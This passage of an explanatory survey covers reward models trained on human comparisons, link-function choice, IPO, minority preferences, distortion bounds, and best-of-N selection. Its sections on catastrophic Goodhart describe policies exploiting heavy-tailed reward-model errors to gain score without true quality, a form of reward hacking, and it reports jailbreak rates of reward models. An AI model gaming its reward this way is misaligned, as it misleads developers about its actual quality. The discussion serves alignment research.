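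In 2015 the estimated index of value added was 0.854 for all firms and 0.786 for those without patents, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference from 0.035 to 0.109. The difference shows that even among the largest firms, the larger ones were less likely to have no patents.

But the effect was small. By Ji and colleagues' formula, these two estimates imply that q falls roughly as x^(−0.1), so a tenfold increase in size makes a firm only about a fifth less likely to go without a patent. If noise alone explained this, the noise would need a far heavier tail than the Cauchy distribution, whose tail has an exponent of 1. A more plausible explanation may be that some very large firms have little to patent. The test shows that a standard logistic or normal model in value added is wrong, but not that firms with the same interest in patents make enormous random errors.

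Ji and colleagues also describe a second interpretation. If the reward of applying for a patent grows with the logarithm of value added, as τ·log x, and the noise is logistic, then q falls as x^(−τ), which is also a power law. The same ambiguity between curved rewards and heavy-tailed noise arose with the vouchers. With normal noise, however, a logarithmic reward makes q fall faster than any power of x. The rejection therefore counts against normal noise whether value added enters the model directly or as a logarithm, but against logistic noise only when it enters directly.

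Firms made the decisions in this application. To run the same test on one person's preferences, an analyst would need a record in which the stakes vary about as widely as firm sizes do, and lunch prices vary too little for that.

### Replacing the noise or putting bounds on it

An analyst who doubts the logistic curve can estimate the shape of the tails from the data. *Parametric links for binary choice models* (Koenker and Yoon, 2009) studies two families of curves for doing this. The Gosset link assumes Student-t noise and estimates its degrees of freedom. It gives the Cauchy curve at one degree of freedom and approaches the normal curve as the degrees of freedom increase. The Pregibon link has two parameters, which control skewness and tail weight.

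Koenker and Yoon find that the wrong link can cause serious bias when the choice probabilities have to be accurate. Their example is propensity score matching, in which researchers compare people who received a treatment with untreated people who were equally likely to receive it. The bias can be large when nearly everyone of some kind receives the treatment. On the common scale, a gap that gives a 99.9 per cent chance of treatment under the logistic curve gives only 95 per cent under the Cauchy, so one such person in twenty would go untreated instead of one in a thousand. Koenker and Yoon also report that Bayesian estimates of these models are competitive with maximum likelihood, though the Bayesian intervals are less reliable.

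Extra parameters help less when predicting a situation that has never occurred. Denmark's tax on new cars, for example, has long been among the highest in the world and has varied little. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study in which Gillingham and colleagues inferred car owners' preferences from data collected under this tax, then predicted that lowering it and increasing the tax on petrol would benefit most citizens, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. It may be impossible to check the noise assumed in such a prediction against existing data.

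Christensen and Connault (2019), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, calculate the smallest and largest values such a prediction could take if the noise distribution varied within a neighbourhood of the assumed one and the rest of the model stayed fixed. As the neighbourhood grows, these limits approach those that hold with no assumption about the noise's shape. Their applications include models in which people or firms make a series of decisions, like those in IRL.

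In the survey with a highest price of £100, 10 per cent of people would pay that price. An exponential curve predicts that 1 per cent would pay £200, but any share from zero to 10 per cent is compatible with the survey. The mean has no upper limit. Moving one person in a thousand from a value of £100 to £100,000 raises the mean by about £100, and few surveys would be large enough to detect that person.

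### A hundred million trips

Barnes and colleagues' Google Maps study uses 110 million trips, far more data than any of these surveys has. An earlier version of their paper, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), explains how they extended IRL to road networks with hundreds of millions of states. They compressed the network, processed different areas in parallel and found better starting values for the calculations.

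Barnes and colleagues also had to decide how to model the travellers' planning. Deterministic planners, which always take the best route, need little computation, while policies that allow for randomness need more but are more robust. Their method, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, lets the analyst choose a compromise between the two by setting a planning horizon.

The improvement in recommended routes is strong evidence that inferred rewards are useful for ordinary navigation, but it is an average over trips, so common routes dominate it. If a particular danger mattered on one trip in 100,000 and the program got all of those trips wrong, its accuracy over all trips would fall by only 0.001 percentage points. A record of 110 million trips would contain about 1,100 such trips, which could be enough to learn people's preference about the danger if the model has a feature for it and someone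 examines those trips separately.

More data helps less with preferences that nobody violates. The vegetarian's 2,000 lunches supported a reward gap of at least about 7.6, and 110 million occasions would raise that minimum to only 18.5. Pooling all the travellers can also hide minority preferences, as it did with the customers who avoid pork.

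## Reward models trained on human comparisons of AI outputs

Chatbot developers also pool the choices of many people. They show raters a prompt with two answers from a language model and record which answer each rater prefers. They then train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that turns its internal state into a single number. For a prompt x, each comparison adds

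−log σ(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer))

to the loss, where σ is the logistic function. This is the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, so the reward model measures reward in units of the raters' noise.

Developers use the finished reward model in RLHF or best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes N answers and the user sees the one with the highest score.

The logistic loss is still the usual choice, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes it as a standard component of reward models that output a number. The main alternatives to these models are language models that write a critique before they judge. In that paper's comparison, a Bradley-Terry model with 27 billion parameters averaged 68.6 over four benchmarks, while a critique-writing model of the same size and from the same developer averaged 69.9. The Bradley-Terry model had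 the highest score of any model compared on one of the four benchmarks.

Many leaderboards, including LM Arena, also use the Bradley-Terry model to rank chatbots, according to Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*. They warn that a wrong link function can bias the scores. They propose estimating the preference probabilities with any machine-learning method, then computing a score from those probabilities, such as each chatbot's average win rate.

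Reward models are trained on far fewer comparisons per answer than leaderboards have per chatbot. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that LM Arena had 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots, or about 26,000 for each, while an answer in a reward model's training data usually appears in only one comparison. The reward model therefore has to estimate the difference in reward between two answers mostly from comparisons of similar answers.

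### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that the logistic curve is not essential. To pick the best of several answers, a reward model only has to score the better of any two answers higher, a property they call order consistency. Any increasing transformation of the true reward has this property, so it picks the same answer. They assume only that raters are right more often when the two answers differ more in true reward, and the normal, logistic and Cauchy curves all satisfy this assumption.

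They also tested a simpler method. It labels every preferred answer a win and every rejected one a loss, trains an ordinary classifier to predict wins from one answer at a time, and uses the predicted log-odds as the reward. In more than 12,000 runs with six language models, existing reward models labelled the comparisons in place of human raters, with error rates between 5 and 38 per cent. The score was the improvement from picking the best of 500 answers. The Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong, and the classifiers did better otherwise.

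The simulated raters' errors followed the logistic curve, so the Bradley-Terry model had the right link, yet it often lost. That supports the claim that the link matters little for picking the best answer, although the experiments didn't include heavy-tailed errors. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) partly fill this gap in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They prove that if the noise has the same distribution for every answer, a Bradley-Terry model with unlimited comparisons of random pairs will rank the answers by their average reward. The noise can be heavy-tailed, as long as it has an average.

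The guarantee for the sizes of the reward gaps is much weaker. Sun and colleagues' bound grows with the slope of the inverted logistic curve, which is very steep for near-unanimous choices. They suggest comparing answers fairly close in reward, so the data would contain few strong preferences.

### Trade-offs between prompts and between goals

Ranking the answers to each prompt is not enough to choose between two language models, because one model may be better on some prompts and worse on others. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove this with two models that differ on only two prompts. Suppose the first model gives a more accurate dose for a medicine and the second writes a funnier limerick. Two users agree about which dose and which limerick is better, but one cares more about doses and the other about limericks. Their comparisons are identical, so any method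 that uses only these comparisons must pick the same model for both users, which is the wrong model for one of them.

The theorem covers data that record only which answer is better. Raters' error rates would also reveal something about how much better it is, but only if the analyst knows the link function and the raters are not almost unanimous.

Asking raters to compare answers to different prompts might help. Sun and colleagues found that such comparisons improved their reward models, especially when the two answers to each prompt were of similar quality. But their simulated raters had a numerical score for every answer, while a person may have no clear view on whether a good limerick is better than a mediocre answer about a drug dose.

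The same difficulty arises when a developer trains one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and adds their scores. Suppose raters choose the harmless answer over the harmful one 99.9 per cent of the time, but the harmful one is eight steps more helpful, where a step is a difference that raters get right 75 per cent of the time. The logistic and Cauchy curves both rank the answers correctly on each quality, but they lead to different totals. Under the logistic curve, the difference in harmlessness is 6.3 steps, so the harmful answer has the higher total. Under the Cauchy curve, it is 318 steps, so the harmless answer does.

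### Near-certain preferences and the distance penalty

If RLHF applies a penalty of c times the KL divergence from the original language model, the best policy multiplies that model's odds between two answers by exp(gap/c), where gap is the difference in their rewards. Widening all the reward gaps therefore changes the chatbot's behaviour even if the answers keep the same ranking.

In 2023 Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed that this causes problems when preferences are nearly certain. If a share p of choices favours one answer, the Bradley-Terry gap is log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper limit. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) recounts that when p reaches 1, the policy overfits however large c is. This happens easily in practice, because if raters compare two answers only once, the observed p is either 0 or 1. A separate, regularised reward model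 keeps the gap finite, but DPO doesn't have one. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), Azar and colleagues regarded this as the loss of an important safeguard.

The proposed remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the log-odds with the probability itself. It maximises the average probability that the chatbot's answer beats a comparison answer, minus the same penalty. Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B equal probability, and the comparison answer is equally likely to be either. The log-odds of A under the best policy are then log(p/(1 − p))/c for the standard objective and (p − ½)/c for IPO. The table shows how often the trained chatbot would give answer A, as a percentage.

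| Choices of A over B | Standard, c = 1 | Standard, c = 10 | IPO, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75 | 53 | 56 |
| 90% | 90 | 55 | 60 |
| 99% | 99 | 61 | 62 |
| 99.9% | 99.9 | 67 | 62 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 62 |

With the standard objective, a unanimous preference overrides any penalty. IPO prevents this, but it also gives a preference that raters follow in 99 of 100 comparisons almost the same effect as a unanimous one. IPO therefore suits a developer who distrusts unanimity in small samples, but it discards most of what a large sample would reveal about strong preferences.

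The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) mentions a small synthetic experiment in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO controls only the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers in each comparison. That ratio would stay the same even if both answers lost most of their probability to a third answer that no rater has seen. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) still studies IPO, and describes it as a way to reduce overfitting in methods that rely on the Bradley-Terry model, including RLHF.

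### A minority that cares twenty times as much

Suppose 90 per cent of raters prefer answer A by 1 unit of reward, the other 10 per cent prefer B by 20, and everyone chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1. Averaged over all raters, B is better by 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1. But the majority chooses A 73.1 per cent of the time and the minority almost never does, so A wins 66 per cent of the pooled comparisons. A reward model trained on these comparisons scores A 0.65 higher than B.

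If the minority preferred B by 2,000, B's average lead would grow to 199, but the pooled choices would still be 66 to 34 for A. Each comparison counts once, however strongly the rater feels, so a tenth of the raters cannot shift the result by more than ten points. Given the majority's preference for A, B would win the pooled comparisons only if the minority made up more than 32 per cent of the raters.

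A heavier tail doesn't solve this. If everyone's errors follow the Cauchy curve, A wins 68 per cent of the comparisons, and an analyst who uses that curve infers that A is better by 0.62. Pooling mixes the minority's near-unanimous choices with everyone else's, and no single curve can separate them. The methods Kallus proposed for learning the curve from the data have the same limitation.

If the developer knows which raters belong to the minority and fits them separately, the tail of the error distribution matters again. B has the higher average only if the minority's inferred gap is above 9. With logistic errors, the minority almost never chooses A, and about 8,000 choices of B in a row would support a gap of only 9. With Cauchy errors, the minority chooses A 1.6 per cent of the time, so 1,000 choices would give a rough estimate of the true gap.

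### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues treat minority preferences as a case of hidden context, meaning information that affects the raters' answers but isn't available to the reward model. In their example, a chatbot advises American students on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal programme for low-income students. If the reward model is trained on everyone's choices, the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. This spares most students a little reading, but a few may miss the aid they need to afford college.

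When raters disagree, a Bradley-Terry model trained on their comparisons provably ranks answers by Borda count, a score from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another answer from the dataset, so the ranking can depend on which other answers the dataset contains. Suppose raters make no errors, 90 per cent of them rank A first and B second, and 10 per cent rank B first and A last. A wins 90 per cent of its comparisons with every other answer. B wins only 10 per cent of its comparisons with A but all of its comparisons with the rest. If the dataset contains eight answers besides A and B, the two tie at 90 per cent, and adding a ninth puts B ahead. The extra answers show how far down the minority ranks A, but not how strongly they dislike it, since a utility loss of 20 and one of 2,000 can produce the same ranking.

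Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove a more general result. Even with unlimited comparisons of every pair, no method can always recover the order of the answers by average reward without seeing the hidden context. They don't conclude that developers should always maximise the average, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also point out that the Borda count gives raters a reason to lie, because someone who likes A best and B second could help A by ranking B last.

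Distributional preference learning, a proposed improvement to these reward models, gives each answer a distribution of rewards. One version uses a normal distribution, and the other uses a set of fixed reward levels with a probability for each. Both versions were tested on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Raters chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful answer in the other half. The models received no label showing which question the raters had answered.

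In the table, the jailbreak rate is the share of trick prompts for which the reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of ordinary comparisons in which it agreed with the raters about which answer was more helpful. The cautious rows use the lowest percentile of each answer's distribution instead of its average.

| Training data and method | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
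|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, normal distribution | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both, normal distribution, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both, fixed levels | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, fixed levels, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Using the learned reward distributions cautiously cut the jailbreak rate to roughly half the standard model's in the best case, but lowered helpfulness accuracy by two percentage points. Learning a distribution without using it cautiously raised the jailbreak rate. The distributions do detect disagreement. In the version that learns a normal distribution, the text of an answer explained 89 per cent of the variation in reward when the model was trained only on helpfulness comparisons, and 53 per cent when it was trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.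 But the impossibility theorem still applies, so the spread of a distribution is not a reliable measure of how much a minority cares.

### How much pooling can cost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses a method's distortion to measure the loss in average reward. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average reward to the average reward of the policy the method learns. For example, suppose option A is worth 1 to 90% of people and nothing to the rest, while option B is worth 20 to the other 10% and nothing to the majority. A averages 0.9 and B averages 2, so choosing A gives a ratio of 2.2. If B is worth 2,000 to the minority, the ratio rises to 222.

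If each person's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with rewards between 0 and 1, the lowest distortion any method can guarantee is about β/2. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best possible average reward to the average reward the method achieves, and β measures how reliably people choose the output they prefer. The limit grows with β because more reliable choices reveal less about how strongly people prefer one output to another. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons, reaches this limit. With β = 20, it guarantees about a tenth of the best possible average reward.

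RLHF has higher distortion even without a limit on the distance from the reference model, and exponentially higher distortion with one. If the compared answers aren't independent draws from the same distribution, its distortion has no upper bound. These are worst-case results. Gölz and colleagues call the distortion of RLHF a pressing open question, especially when the compared answers come from the reference model itself. They also ask whether a little additional information could lower the limit on distortion.

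### Asking people how much they care

Whitfill and Slocum argue that alignment needs cardinal feedback, which records how much better one answer is than another, and they collected such judgements. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary least-squares regression on accurate reports converges on the average reward. In the example with A and B, the average of 130 random raters' reports would favour B about 98 per cent of the time, while no number of pooled comparisons between the two answers would favour B that reliably.

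However, an average of reported intensities is easy to distort. If one rater in a thousand enters 10,000 to make a point, the average moves by 10. The shorebird survey had this problem, with about a fifth of respondents accepting a $10,000 tax. Capping the reports would limit the distortion but also understate the strongest sincere preferences. Measuring intensity in money is also a problem, because the students who most need to hear about the Pell Grant are the least able to pay for the information.

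Accounting for rare minorities also requires large samples. If one rater in a thousand prefers B by 2,000 and the rest prefer A by 1, B is better on average by about 1. But 37 per cent of samples of 1,000 raters would include nobody from the minority, so every rater in those samples would report preferring A.

### Heavy tails in the reward model's errors

A reward model's errors also have a tail, separate from the tail of the noise in people's choices. Even if raters' errors are thin-tailed, the reward model could occasionally give a terrible answer an enormous score. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study how such errors affect RLHF. They write the reward model's score as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail falls more slowly than any exponential, which includes power laws and some thinner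 tails, such as the lognormal.

If the scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average score with as small a KL divergence from the reference model as the developer likes. Suppose the reference model's answers score above t with probability 1/t², so one in a million scores above 1,000. A policy that raises that probability to one in a hundred adds about 20 to the average score, with a KL divergence of 0.08. Raising the probability of scores above 100,000 to one in ten thousand also adds about 20, but with a KL divergence of 0.001. If the tail is instead exponential, with probability exp(−t), each of these changes adds about 10 to the average score and has a KL divergence of about 10.

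When the high scores come from errors, the chatbot gains nothing in true reward. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They prove that selecting only answers with very high scores has a similar effect. If the true reward V and the error X are independent standard normal variables, an answer that scores 10 has an expected true reward of 5. If X is Cauchy instead, the expected true reward is only about 0.2, because a large error is a much more likely explanation for the score.

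Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty can raise the true reward without limit if the reward model's errors are thin-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward is itself thin-tailed and unbounded. They doubt that this independence holds in practice. In 2023 Leo Gao and colleagues found that optimising too hard against a reward model eventually made the true quality worse, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that this happens because the errors and the true reward are not independent.

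Kwa and colleagues measured the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 random strings of text looked approximately normal, as did the larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. It was unclear whether the larger model's scores for random strings were also approximately normal. A search for high-scoring texts found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. Outputting that text 1 per cent of the time would raise the average score by only 0.019 (Kwa and colleagues report 0.026), while the KL divergence would be 13.35.

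These results are consistent with thin tails, but Kwa and colleagues could observe only scores, not errors. They consider it unusual, though possible, for errors to be heavy-tailed when scores are not. They also searched only a small part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts.

Capping the scores would prevent catastrophic Goodhart, but Kwa and colleagues warn that it can do harm when the true reward is heavy-tailed. For example, a trading program with capped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. The choice model can also affect the errors. Large gaps are much harder to estimate precisely with the Cauchy curve than with the logistic, so a developer who adopts the Cauchy curve to protect strong preferences might get a reward model with larger errors.

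### Adapting to the tail of each prompt

The upper tail of the score distribution can differ between prompts. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, use its shape to decide how far to trust high scores when choosing among N answers. They rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1 and assume that the probability of a score within u of the top is u^(1/κ). They call the tail heavy when κ is large, which here means that many answers score close to the maximum. The share of answers scoring above 0.9 is 79 per cent at κ = 10, compared with one in ten billion at κ = 0.1.

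Their method estimates κ from the highest scores for each prompt and sets

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀),

where κ₀ is the median estimate over all prompts. It then picks an answer with score r with probability proportional to

(1 + (α − 1)·r/λ)^(1/(α−1)),

where λ controls how strongly the method favours high scores. As κ approaches zero, this becomes the exponential exp(r/λ), and for very large κ it becomes the straight line 1 + r/λ. With λ = 0.1, an answer that scores 1 is 148 times as likely to be picked as one that scores 0.5 under the exponential rule, but only 1.8 times as likely under the linear one. For a prompt with the median κ, the ratio is 2.9.

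Hsu and colleagues tested this on mathematics and chemistry questions with known answers, using three language models, four reward models and up to 1,024 answers per prompt. As the number of answers grew, always taking the highest score typically improved accuracy at first and then reduced it. A cautious linear rule avoided the decline but soon stopped improving. In the main comparisons, the adaptive rule reached a higher peak than the cautious one and avoided the later decline. In some combinations it only matched the better of the two fixed rules. The results were similar on 805 open-ended prompts, where another reward model supplied the "true" reward.

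The estimate of κ is noisy when N is small because it uses only about √N scores. Its standard error is about 18 per cent of κ with 1,024 answers and 38 per cent with 50. Because κ₀ is the median, the method also treats half of the prompts as heavy-tailed, whatever the reward model. A cluster of scores near the maximum doesn't show whether those scores are wrong, since an easy question can have many good answers.
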